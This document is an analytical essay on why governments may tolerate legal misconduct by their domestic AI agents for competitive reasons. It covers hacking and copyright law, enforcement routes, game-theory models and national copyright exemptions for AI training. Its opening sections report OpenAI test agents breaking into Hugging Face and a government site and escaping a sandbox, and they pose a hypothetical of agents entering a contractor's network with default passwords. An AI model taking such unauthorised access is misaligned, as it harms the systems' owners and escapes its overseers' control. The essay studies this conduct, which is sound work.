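# Why states tolerate misconduct by their own AI agents to stay competitive

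## What agent misconduct is and who can act against it

In the United States, a company whose AI agent breaks into another company's servers may avoid charges that a human hacker would probably face. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a human who took the same steps would almost certainly be charged under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law. No prosecutor had filed charges by mid-October, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026).

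Part of that gap comes from the wording of the law, which depends on what a defendant knew and intended. Part of it may come from choice, because governments that want a strong AI industry also decide whether to pursue its agents when they break rules, and a government that fears falling behind a rival may prefer to be lenient. It is hard to judge how much weak enforcement this fear explains, because a lenient state and a state with no usable law look much the same from outside.

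### Agents and misconduct

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as browsing, running code or buying, with little step-by-step direction. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2025) describes language models as "copilots" that produce content on request, and agents as "autopilots" that plan and act for a user. Other definitions differ mainly in detail. To be included in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), each of the 30 products had to make at least three calls to outside tools on its own, accept a broad task without step-by-step instructions, and be able to change things on a computer as well as read them.

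Their index leaves out systems that companies use only internally. That makes sense for a catalogue of products, but enforcement needs to cover them too. The agents that entered Hugging Face were experimental models in a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

An agent is domestic to a state if a company based there built or runs it. OpenAI's agents are domestic to the United States and foreign to Australia, where, as Mills notes, they also breached a government health website. Some agents are arguably domestic to two states. Nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues examined depend on three American model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini. If a European firm builds a shopping agent on one of these, its own government and the US government each have a domestic company with a stake in how the agent fares.

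Agent misconduct is behaviour by an AI agent that breaks a law, a contract or a website's stated access rules. Calling behaviour misconduct does not settle who is responsible for it or imply that the software had a guilty mind.

### A scale of severity

A mild form of misconduct is ignoring robots.txt, a file that sets out which pages of a website automated visitors may fetch. Compliance is voluntary, and the standard published by the Internet Engineering Task Force in 2022 specifies that the file's rules are not a form of access authorisation. Breaching a site's terms of service is more serious, because the terms are a contract offered to visitors, and many sites use them to ban automated access. The owner can sue, but usually has to show that the visitor accepted the terms. If an agent clicked "I agree", it is also unclear who is bound by the contract.

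The third kind of misconduct is copying protected works, which infringes copyright unless the owner gave permission or an exception applies. Some countries have written exceptions for computer analysis. These disputes mostly stay in the civil courts. American criminal copyright law may require proof that the defendant acted "willfully", which the legal forum Just Security defines as knowing that the act was unlawful and intending to do it anyway.

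The fourth kind of misconduct is entering accounts without permission, and it matters a good deal whose permission counts. In March 2026 a federal district court ordered the AI company Perplexity to stop using its browser agent to shop for Amazon's customers, according to Wu's commentary for a Harvard law journal. The customers wanted the agent in their accounts, but Amazon did not. The order is preliminary, and a federal appeals court heard argument on it in June, according to *AI Agents and the CFAA* (Kerr, 2026).

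Breaking into systems is the gravest kind of agent misconduct. Researchers at the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab hold that hacking means getting past a security barrier, and that odd or unwelcome behaviour alone does not count. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly ties hacking to exploiting weaknesses in a system.

Whether breaking a computer owner's rules counts as hacking was disputed for decades. American prosecutors once charged a woman under the hacking statute for creating a fake Myspace profile. The Supreme Court has since favoured a narrower reading, under which the user must reach systems or information that are off limits, and the Justice Department now follows it, according to TechPlugged's *Security experts will not be charged with hacking crimes*. On that reading, an agent that only violates terms of service is probably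 not hacking.

The scale ranks misconduct by the rule the agent broke, which is only a rough guide to the damage. Copying millions of books could harm their authors far more than a brief intrusion would harm a well-defended company.

### Who can act

Public enforcement is action by regulators, prosecutors or attorneys general. Private enforcement consists of lawsuits by those the conduct harmed or by other private parties. The remedies differ enough that it matters who brings the case.

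| Who acts | Type of enforcement | Usual remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Public | Fines, orders to change conduct, withdrawal of a product from the market |
| Prosecutors | Public | Criminal fines, prison for individuals |
| States and provinces | Public | Civil penalties, injunctions (court orders to do or stop something), surrender of profits |
| Private plaintiffs | Private | Damages, injunctions |
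| Foreign authorities | Public | Fines, orders and market bans within their own territory |

Prosecutors can seek the heaviest penalties but have the hardest case to prove. Justice Department policy requires them to show in a CFAA case that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. No employee of OpenAI told the agents to attack anyone. Leonard Bailey, who once led a cybersecurity unit at the department, told Johnson that he would not look to a CFAA charge under the present statute. But Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, argued in the same article that while the first company to suffer such an incident could plead surprise, nobody can claim ignorance of what these systems do after several incidents. If courts accept that reasoning, each break-in will make knowledge easier to prove. Even then, knowing that agents sometimes hack would be weak evidence that a defendant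 knew about a particular intrusion.

Civil routes avoid some of this difficulty. The CFAA carries civil as well as criminal liability, as the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out. Some of Johnson's interviewees suggested that the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection regulator, could treat agent hacks as an unfair or deceptive trade practice.

State governments have similar tools. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 for unfair competition and public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a whole community shares. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, according to Xinhua, along with restitution, surrender of profits and binding orders. If a court counted one violation for each of the roughly 700 agents involved, the penalties would total $3.5 million, which is trivial for a company of that size. The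 orders and the claim on profits probably matter more. Other states, in a coalition of 15, have begun by demanding an account of the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

Private plaintiffs can sue when governments do not act. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in September, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents", as Lotz reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026). The group relies on a California hacking statute that covers anyone who knowingly "causes" unauthorised access. It also cites a provision, in force since January 2026, that bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*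 (2026). The group must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, and OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

Foreign authorities have little power over a company's conduct at home, but they control access to their own markets. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT went offline in the country for about a month.

### Tolerance and what resembles it

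Tolerance is a state's choice to permit, ignore, delay or lightly punish misconduct that it could act against. A legislature may permit misconduct by exempting an industry from a rule that binds everyone else. Officials may decline to investigate, postpone the date on which a duty takes effect, or settle for remedies so weak that a company can treat them as a running cost. A national government can also block other enforcers, for instance by stopping its states or provinces from applying their own rules.

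Legal permission belongs in this group when lawmakers lift a rule that would otherwise have applied, because they are making the same choice as in the other cases, only earlier and in public. It fits awkwardly because conduct that the law permits is no longer unlawful.

The words "could act against" exclude three situations that are easy to mistake for tolerance. One is that no law applies. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, argues that hacking law rests on the assumption that a human intended the break-in. The law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in Britain's 1990 hacking statute, because it is unclear whether negligently or recklessly releasing a harmful system is an offence. California's law on advanced AI did not oblige OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI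 Law*.

A gap like this is excusable at first, but less so once a government knows about it and has a proposed remedy. Mills reports that in the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to the operators of AI agents. Congress would be tolerating misconduct if it let such a bill fail to protect American companies, but not if it did so because the bill was poorly drafted.

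In other cases the state has a law but lacks the capacity to use it. An enforcer has to trace an act to a responsible person before it can punish anyone. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user who accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up a slow home internet connection. Many agents from several companies work on the problem. Months later the FBI arrives, because some of them had entered default passwords and used a nearby defence contractor's network. By then several of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one approved the plan.

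Real enforcers already face a milder version of this problem. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index, and most of the agents do not identify themselves as AI to outsiders by default, so a website owner may never learn that an agent visited the site. Legal powers to compel disclosure only partly solve the problem. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little beyond public material and redacted messages, as Johnson reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026).

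The remaining possibility is that a court or prosecutor examined the conduct and judged it lawful on its merits. In 2021, the Supreme Court read the hacking statute narrowly in a case about a police officer who looked up a licence plate for money. AI companies benefit from the ruling, but there is little reason to think the Court meant to favour them.

There is also a principled case for restraint unrelated to national rivalry. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that fear of new technology repeatedly produces brittle special rules that entrench established firms and discourage experiment. A government persuaded by this would hesitate to write new laws for agents, but it would have no obvious reason to stop applying existing ones, since Dickinson also objects that special rules displace long-standing legal principles.

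To tell these situations apart, we need evidence of what officials could do and why they held back, and both are often hidden. The FBI declined to comment on the Hugging Face break-in two days after OpenAI disclosed it, as Combs reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026). That silence is equally consistent with a decision to do nothing and with a confidential investigation. Public acts such as exemptions, postponed deadlines and withdrawn cases are better evidence because they leave a record and often a stated reason.

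### Industrial policy

Industrial policy is government action to strengthen chosen industries at home, commonly through subsidies, cheap credit, public purchasing, research funding and trade barriers. A national AI strategy is a government's published plan for its AI industry, together with the orders and laws that carry it out. China's 2017 plan set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and the United States titled its 2025 plan *Winning the Race*. Such plans mostly cover chips, electricity, money and skills, but they also tend to include promises to lighten regulation. The government that promotes the industry usually also appoints the officials who police it, and it can help a company without budgeting any money by choosing not to enforce the rules against it.

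### What crawlers can tell us about agents

Much of the available evidence predates capable agents. It concerns crawlers, the programs that collect web pages in bulk, and the use of those pages to train AI models. It is still relevant because it involves many of the same companies and the same rules (robots.txt, terms of service, copyright and hacking law). Governments have had years to decide how strictly to apply those rules to crawlers, but their record on agents covers little more than a year. Agents also read and copy web pages as they work, so a ruling on scraping can apply to them directly.

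The comparison with crawlers is weaker for severe misconduct, partly because agents can act as well as copy. Staufer and colleagues draw a related distinction between chatbots, which often do harm when a person acts on their output, and agents, which can do harm directly, for example by hacking a website. Responsibility is also easier to trace with a crawler, because its operator decides what it collects and whether it obeys robots.txt, whereas an agent may find a method that nobody at the company considered. The state also benefits more from lenient scraping rules, which give its developers training data they all need, than from a break-in at another company's servers. A government could therefore allow scraping and prosecute break-ins without being inconsistent.

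## Why leniency can pay for a government

Whether a government gains by punishing its own AI companies depends partly on where the victims live. If most live abroad, the government bears the burden of enforcement while foreigners get most of the protection. Officials who dislike what the agents did may still conclude that their country does better by tolerating it.

### A model of the choice

Suppose that a state's domestic agents cause harm of size H each year. A share d of that harm falls at home and the rest falls abroad. Enforcement prevents a share p of it, since fines and prosecutions deter some misconduct and miss the rest. It also brings a competitive loss, L, because companies spend money on compliance, release products later and lose some customers and investors to foreign rivals. A government that counts only the effects on its own residents gains from enforcing when

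p × d × H > L

The left side is the harm that enforcement spares people at home. Whatever it spares foreigners does not enter the calculation.

Suppose two rival states are in the same position. The numbers here are invented to illustrate the incentives. Each state's agents cause harm of 100, with 20 falling at home (d = 0.2) and 80 on the other state. If a state enforces its rules, it prevents half of the harm its agents cause (p = 0.5) but loses 30 (L = 30). The rival gains 20 of that as new business, and the remaining 10 is lost to both.

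A state that enforces alone spares its own residents 10 in harm but loses 30, for a net result of −20. Its rival suffers 40 less harm and gains 20 in business, for a total of +60. If both enforce, each gets −20 from its own enforcement and +60 from the other's, for a total of +40.

| | Rival tolerates | Rival enforces |
|---|---|---|
| **State tolerates** | State 0, rival 0 | State +60, rival −20 |
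| **State enforces** | State −20, rival +60 | State +40, rival +40 |

Both states would prefer joint enforcement to joint tolerance, but each still tolerates misconduct, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival tolerates misconduct, a state gets 0 by tolerating it too and −20 by enforcing. If the rival enforces, the state gets +60 by tolerating and +40 by enforcing. Tolerating is better by 20 in either case because enforcement brings a competitive loss of 30 and a domestic benefit of only 10.

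Better policing would not solve the problem in this example, because even preventing all the harm would save only 20 at home, less than the loss of 30. With the other numbers unchanged, the state would enforce only if L fell below 10 or if more than 60% of the harm occurred at home. More capable agents could also change the result by raising H, though they might raise L too.

Two states that face the same choice every year have another way to escape mutual tolerance. Each can enforce for as long as the other does, and return to tolerance for good if the other cheats. A state that cheats then gets 60 once and nothing afterwards, while a state that keeps the bargain gets 40 a year. Keeping the bargain is worthwhile if each state values next year's payoff at a third or more of this year's. But each state has to notice when the other cheats, which is difficult because a government that quietly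 drops cases can blame weak evidence or a badly written statute.

The model treats a government as a single actor, which is a serious simplification. A company that sues over a break-in weighs its own damage against its legal bill and has no reason to consider L. A national government that wants leniency may therefore have to restrain other enforcers as well as its own prosecutors.

The gain from leniency also depends on the country, since one with almost no AI industry has little to lose from strictness. Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, finds that most countries have not adopted nationalist AI policies, and that those that have tend to be rich and already strong in AI, such as the United States, China and the European Union. Beggar-thy-neighbour policies benefit one country at the expense of others. Aaronson applies the idea to subsidies,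 data rules and export controls on chips, but it also fits tolerance of AI agents' misconduct when most victims are abroad, because the home industry benefits while foreigners bear much of the harm.

### Two published models

The competitive loss from regulating depends partly on what companies can threaten to do. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe the dealings between companies and governments as a three-step game. First, a government decides whether to regulate conduct on its own territory. Companies then either comply or evade the rules by moving the activity to a country with lighter ones while still serving customers in the first country. If they evade, the government can tolerate it or escalate, for example by extending its law to conduct abroad.

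Google's book-scanning project is an example of evasion. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on fair use, a flexible exception in American copyright law. Europeans could still use the service, but the copying took place beyond the reach of European copyright. The article's example of escalation is the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law. A court had ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, and Congress responded by requiring American companies to hand over data wherever they keep it.

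This game can end in no regulation, compliance, a mixture of compliance and evasion, or companies leaving the market. When several governments play, a company can also share its gains with a country that treats it leniently. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation while other EU countries bore much of the cost. They expect AI rules to remain fragmented, with occasional cooperation between allies. In a shorter account, they interpret President Trump's January 2025 order on AI, which rescinded several of his predecessor's safety measures, as a move in this game that signals light regulation to investors.

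The game fits agent misconduct only partly. Its evaders move to places where the activity may be legal, while companies whose agents misbehave mostly stay where they are and break rules that already apply. The game is more useful for explaining why a government might fear enforcing those rules, since a company that can move can threaten to leave.

An older model shows how rivalry can reduce caution even when nobody can move. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

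A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The paper solves for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n, so the expected cost is ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

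s = μ / (e × n)

or full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams the risk is 80%. If there are two teams and enmity falls by half, the risk disappears. Information makes things worse in this example, because the risk rises from 50% to about 67% if the two teams know their own capabilities, or everybody's.

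In the race model, a disaster hurts the team that causes it as much as anyone else, yet teams still cut corners on safety. If we read the teams as states and safety as enforcement, this suggests a limit to the simple formula. A state that bears more of the harm may still not enforce its rules if it sees enough value in coming first, or enough danger in coming second.

That conclusion assumes a winner-takes-all race, which may not describe AI well. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If leads shrink that quickly, a state loses less by enforcing its rules than the race model implies. The model also concerns a single catastrophe, so it applies more to dangerous agents than to scraping.

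### Does enforcement really cost competitiveness?

Officials know little about the size of L, and there is a respectable argument that it is small. Vice President JD Vance told the European Union in 2025 that it was "late to the race" in AI because its rules had held back progress, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025). Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, accepts that Europe is behind but rejects regulation as the explanation. European companies make up less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, while American companies make up 73%. Bradford attributes the gap mainly to a fragmented European market, weak capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws that discourage risk-taking, and a failure to attract foreign talent.

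This is a good reason to distrust simple comparisons between Europe and America, but it does not show that regulation costs nothing. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, review the evidence and find it mixed. One study they cite, covering 61 countries, found that profits fell by an average of 8% at companies heavily exposed to Europe after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect. Small technology companies had larger declines, while large IT service providers had no significant decline. Meyers and de Streel (2026), in *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, find that the effect of regulation depends on how the rules are designed. They credit a mandatory European mobile phone standard with helping Nokia and Ericsson become world leaders, but note that the GDPR did not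 produce the thriving privacy technology industry that lawmakers wanted.

Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen found more consistent evidence that uncertainty about rules discourages investment. A company that breaks a law with the government's silent consent cannot know whether the next government will also consent. Because of this uncertainty, leniency may bring a smaller competitive gain than officials expect. An openly stated exemption would give companies more certainty than an unstated practice of not prosecuting.

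Competitiveness can drive tolerance even if officials overestimate what their country would lose by being stricter, because they act on the loss they expect. Bradford argues that fear of losing technological leadership, heightened by rivalry with China, has helped keep the United States from regulating. That fear can be a cause of leniency even if it is exaggerated and leniency is therefore a mistake.

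#### Whether companies leave

Companies have an interest in exaggerating how ready they are to move. Lancieri and colleagues describe evasion as relatively rare, even among sellers of digital goods, partly because governments can retaliate. Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026), in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, compared data-centre openings in 158 countries with changes in laws on sending personal data abroad and found no response in most countries. In one group of economies, openings rose by a third after the rules became as strict as the GDPR. Such laws give companies a reason to process data locally, so the result is not evidence of how companies respond to rules that only add costs.

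The threat to leave is probably weakest in the United States as a whole. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the president could block a departure by restricting exports of AI chips and freezing transactions with foreigners. Most of the data centres these companies use are also in the country. If that is right, the federal government could enforce the law more strictly without losing its leading AI companies, although they might still grow more slowly than Chinese rivals.

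Individual American states have no comparable power to stop a company from moving elsewhere in the country. In Colorado, which passed an AI law in 2024, business leaders say regulation is driving companies away. A chamber of commerce report counted the workers the state had lost along with 98 companies since 2019, according to the business news site PYMNTS. The governor replied that far more companies were arriving than leaving. The count is weak evidence about AI rules because it begins five years before the law and includes companies that considered Colorado but never settled there.

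Britain is a more plausible case of lost activity. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports no known training of frontier models in UK data centres, and developers have named copyright law as one barrier. Training is easier to move than a whole company, so the competitive argument for copyright exemptions is stronger than for most forms of leniency. But the government considers the effect of a broad exemption uncertain and dependent on other barriers.

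Companies can also withhold products without moving. Lancieri and colleagues report that Apple and Meta kept some of their latest AI models out of Europe, citing unpredictable regulation. Moving may become easier too. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* predicts that as AI improves, companies will depend less on specialised workers and choose locations more for computing power, cheap electricity and favourable rules. This is still speculative, but such a shift would raise L for countries that now rely on their skilled workforce to keep companies.

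#### Leniency as sound policy

Some people would defend leniency even if no rival existed. The Cato Institute (2025), a libertarian think tank, argues that the long-run loss from AI regulation is the products and innovations that never appear. Officials may neglect this loss because it is harder to see than other harms. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that AI threatens established interests in education, health care, law and the media, which could use a central regulator to protect themselves. The White House's 2025 AI plan also states that "AI is far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", according to the law firm Spencer Fane.

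Like Dickinson's case for restraint, these arguments support caution about new rules but give little reason to stop applying existing hacking laws. Abiri makes a different objection to the race-based version, arguing that it wrongly assumes that leads last, that regulation greatly slows development, and that security improves on balance.

A government that sincerely believed in early restraint to protect a young technology would treat foreign developers as gently as its own, and would become stricter as the technology matured. A government that worried mainly about competition would have little reason to be lenient with foreign companies.

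### Other explanations for weak enforcement

Capture is the alternative explanation that is hardest to separate from competitiveness. In capture, companies bend public decisions towards their own interests through lobbying, campaign money or control of expertise. Dickinson notes that AI is prone to capture because the technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Officials who lack expertise then seek it from the dominant companies.

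An official captured by industry and one who truly fears a foreign rival may make the same argument for leniency. Abiri reports that OpenAI warned the US government in 2025 of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". According to Lancieri and colleagues, technology companies also cited the innovation race to press California's governor into vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024. Meyers and de Streel suggest a way to tell the two motives apart. They advise suspicion when large established companies push for deregulation and smaller, younger ones oppose it, because a rule that hinders only the incumbents may help the national industry. Their project's supporters included Amazon and Microsoft, and the advice probably runs against those companies' interests.

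A more innocent explanation for leniency is that governments lack the expertise and money to police AI agents. Fewer than 1% of people with AI doctorates go into government, Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute told Axios (*Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, 2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models, has an operating budget of $15 million but needs $84 million a year to carry out its part of the White House plan, according to Axios. The center does not prosecute anyone, but enforcers need its kind of expertise to understand what an agent did.

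Governments set their agencies' budgets, so weak enforcement can be deliberate even when an agency is short of money. *Forbearance* (Holland, 2016) argues that politicians often choose not to punish offenders, in ways they can later reverse, because leniency wins them votes or other benefits. A staff shortage should affect most cases of similar difficulty, so if an agency pursues foreign AI agents but never domestic ones, the shortage is probably not the main reason.

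Unclear law can produce the same inaction. The American hacking statute's requirements about knowledge and intent would be an obstacle even for a prosecutor with no interest in national competitiveness. If unclear law explains the inaction, enforcement should be equally weak against domestic and foreign companies, and it should increase once a court or legislature clarifies the law.

Finally, a government may go easy on a company because it needs that company's technology for defence or intelligence. Just Security argues that the Trump administration focused so much on beating China that it neglected to regulate the most powerful systems, and that the government now depends on, and is exposed to, Anthropic, which makes one of them, Mythos. But dependence does not guarantee leniency. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic faced threats of exclusion from defence contracts after it disputed the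 Pentagon's terms of use.

China combines several of these motives. Zhang (2024) points out in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the Chinese government makes AI policy, invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. Zhang argues that these roles weaken its commitment to strict regulation, and that American limits on chip exports weaken it further. It is hard to say how much of the resulting leniency comes from rivalry and how much from the state's stake in the industry.

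### Five tests

If states tolerate misconduct by their own AI agents to stay competitive, their behavior should show five patterns. Other explanations predict some of the same patterns, so some are better tests of this explanation than others.

| Prediction | Why competitiveness implies it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Officials cite competitiveness when they hold back | They are trying to avoid L | Capture, since lobbyists supply the same argument |
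| 2. Domestic firms fare better than foreign ones for similar conduct | Punishing a foreign firm costs the state little and may help its own firms | Capture, or security dependence on particular suppliers |
| 3. Leniency is greater when the victims are abroad | A smaller d reduces the gain from enforcing | Capture, or incapacity if foreign evidence is hard to obtain |
| 4. Leniency follows rivals' moves | A rival's progress or looser rules can raise L | Security dependence, if rivalry makes a supplier more valuable |
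| 5. Leniency shrinks when organised domestic victims appear | Officials give more weight to harm at home | Capture by a competing lobby |

Officials' statements are easy to find, but they are also the easiest evidence to fake. They are stronger evidence when they appear in a legal document explaining a particular decision than in a speech about winning the AI race. Comparing how officials treat domestic and foreign firms is more informative, because incapacity and unclear law would not explain why officials favour their own companies. However, this comparison requires cases with similar conduct and evidence, which may be rare.

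The fifth test requires a small addition to the formula. When victims organise, officials who hear from them may stop underestimating the harm at home or begin to fear losing votes, even though the harm itself has not grown. If officials act soon after publishers or hospitals mobilise, and the law and the agency's budget have not changed, their earlier leniency was probably a choice.

Timing also makes the fourth test valuable. In the two-state example, L stays fixed, so the rival's choice makes no difference. In practice, companies have more reason to move when a rival loosens its rules, and officials have more reason to worry when a rival pulls ahead. A rise in leniency soon after either event, without a new wave of lobbying, would be hard to explain by capture.

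China's record shows how hard it is to find such a clean case. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that China's leaders have tightened control over technology when they felt strong and loosened it when they felt behind. In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, regulators proposed that companies guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data and outputs, which was effectively impossible. The final rules, published in July, were softer. The change looks like a response to an American lead, but it may also reflect the weak economy at the time, scholars' public criticism of the draft, and quiet lobbying by Baidu and other companies.

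## Copyright exemptions for AI training

Copyright law shows official motives more clearly than China's 2023 rules do, because several governments wrote their leniency into statutes and had to explain it to a legislature. Other governments considered doing the same but held back, so we can ask why they chose differently.

### How an exemption works

Training an AI model requires a great deal of copying. A developer downloads books, articles and pictures, converts them into a form a computer can process, and makes further copies during training. The Japanese copyright scholar Ueno (2024) points out in *'General Understanding' on AI and Copyright in Japan* that even copying that stays inside a company can infringe copyright.

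A text and data mining (TDM) exemption lets people copy works for computer analysis without the owner's permission. If a developer meets the conditions set in advance, the owner has no claim, and the state never has to decide whether to enforce one. Under fair use, the flexible American exception, the developer copies first and a court decides, often years later, whether the copying was lawful.

An exemption for AI training lifts copyright's ban only on copying for that purpose. A developer that bypasses a paywall may still commit an offence, and a chatbot that reproduces a song may still infringe the songwriter's rights.

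### Japan

Japan introduced the world's first text and data mining exemption in 2009, according to Ueno, and replaced it in 2018 with a broader rule, Article 30-4. As translated in Japanese Law Translation's *Copyright Act* (1970), the article lets anyone use a work "in any way and to the extent considered necessary" if the purpose is not to "enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in that work". It gives three examples of such uses: testing certain technologies, analysing data from a large number of works, and computer processing in which no human perceives what the work expresses.

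The theory is that authors earn money from people who read, watch or listen. The Agency for Cultural Affairs' *デジタル化・ネットワーク化の進展に対応した柔軟な権利制限規定に関する基本的な考え方* (2019), a guide to the new rules, says that copying for other purposes does not normally cost authors a sale. Its example of an abuse is a company that invites a crowd to watch a film, supposedly to test video technology. The company needs permission because it is still providing enjoyment.

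The main limit on Japan's exemption is that it does not apply if the use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner". Otherwise the rule is very generous. Ueno, who has called Japan a "paradise" for machine learning, notes that owners cannot opt out, that commercial developers qualify, and that a developer does not even need lawful access to the work.

The government was open about its economic aims. Its 2017 intellectual property programme, reproduced in *「知的財産推進計画２０１７」等で示されている今後の検討課題*, has a heading on "strengthening industrial competitiveness" (in translation) through the use of data and AI. The Agency adds that industry had asked for flexible exceptions and that the government saw the new technologies as a key to higher productivity.

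But officials did not adopt the American-style fair use rule that some businesses had pressed for since at least 2009. The Agency explains that most Japanese companies preferred clear rules to flexible ones. It also feared that a vague exception would encourage unfair copying, because Japan has no fixed statutory damages and copyright owners who sue often spend more than they recover.

#### The 2024 guidance

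Generative AI made the theory harder to defend, because a model trained on novels can write text that competes with novels. A government committee that included Ueno published guidance in March 2024, after a public consultation drew 24,938 comments. The committee concluded that Article 30-4 does not cover training if the developer also has an "enjoyment" purpose, for example if it trains a model further to reproduce particular works.

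A developer's purpose is hard to prove, so the committee discussed what its models' outputs might show about it. The committee decided that a model's occasional reproduction of a training work would not normally show an enjoyment purpose, but that "remarkably frequent" reproduction could count as evidence of one. It added the word "remarkably" after Ueno objected that an earlier draft might make companies feel obliged to prevent any frequent reproduction.

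It is harder to say whether the proviso protects an artist against a model trained only on that artist's work. Copyright does not protect style, so even a large number of imitations may not infringe it. Ueno reports that some commentators would still apply the proviso, because such training could damage the artist's future sales.

The guidance also affects agents that search the web and summarise what they find. These agents may show users parts of the original text, which goes beyond training. The committee thought a separate provision, Article 47-5, could cover this, but only if the agent shows a minor portion of the text and does so incidentally.

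### Singapore

Singapore's Copyright Act of 2021 permits copying for "computational data analysis", which includes using works as examples to improve a computer program. The Singapore Academy of Law's *Reform of the Computational Data Analysis Exception 2025* (2026) concludes that the exception appears to cover the main stages of training a generative model, for both commercial and non-commercial developers.

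The conditions are stricter than Japan's. Under section 244, according to LawPlayer's *Copying or communicating for computational data analysis*, a developer may not use the copy for any other purpose, and may share it only to verify results or for joint research. The developer must have lawful access to the original, which rules out getting around a paywall. If the original was pirated, the exemption usually applies only if the developer did not know. If the copy came from a flagrantly infringing website, the developer must also show that it could not reasonably have known.

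Copyright owners lose much of their power to refuse permission. Section 187 voids any contract term that excludes or restricts the permitted copying, and another section stops owners from avoiding this rule by choosing foreign law for their contracts. Edwin Tong, the minister responsible, told parliament that contracts could otherwise drastically reduce the exemption's benefit.

An owner may control access to a website but may not forbid copying for analysis, which is an awkward combination. The statute gives breach of a database's terms of use as an example of unlawful access. The Academy doubts that an example can make a private breach of contract "unlawful", and recommends changing the text to settle the matter. It opposes giving legal force to robots.txt files that owners use to refuse AI training, partly because the same refusal would be void in a contract.

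Tong said the exemption would support Singapore's "efforts to grow our Artificial Intelligence and technology sectors". He also assured parliament that it would not harm copyright owners, because analysis treats works as data points and does not use their expression. The Academy finds nothing in the exemption's text that limits it to such analysis. A program that learns from prose has to process word choice and word order, which are how an author expresses ideas.

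A developer probably cannot rely on Singapore's exemption if a copyright owner sues in another country over copying that took place there. The exemption covers only the development of a model, so a company can still face claims over what the model produces.

### The European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) contains two exemptions. The first, Article 3, lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums, mine works to which they have lawful access for scientific research. Copyright owners cannot opt out or forbid this mining by contract. Universities may work with private partners, but a body does not qualify if a company controls it and could get preferential access to the results. The preamble says that any harm to owners would be minimal, so member states should not provide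 compensation.

Anyone can rely on Article 4, including commercial developers. It applies unless owners have "expressly reserved" their rights in an appropriate manner, such as by "machine-readable means" for works online. The ban on contractual restrictions does not cover it. The Dutch delegation proposed Article 4 late in the legislative process.

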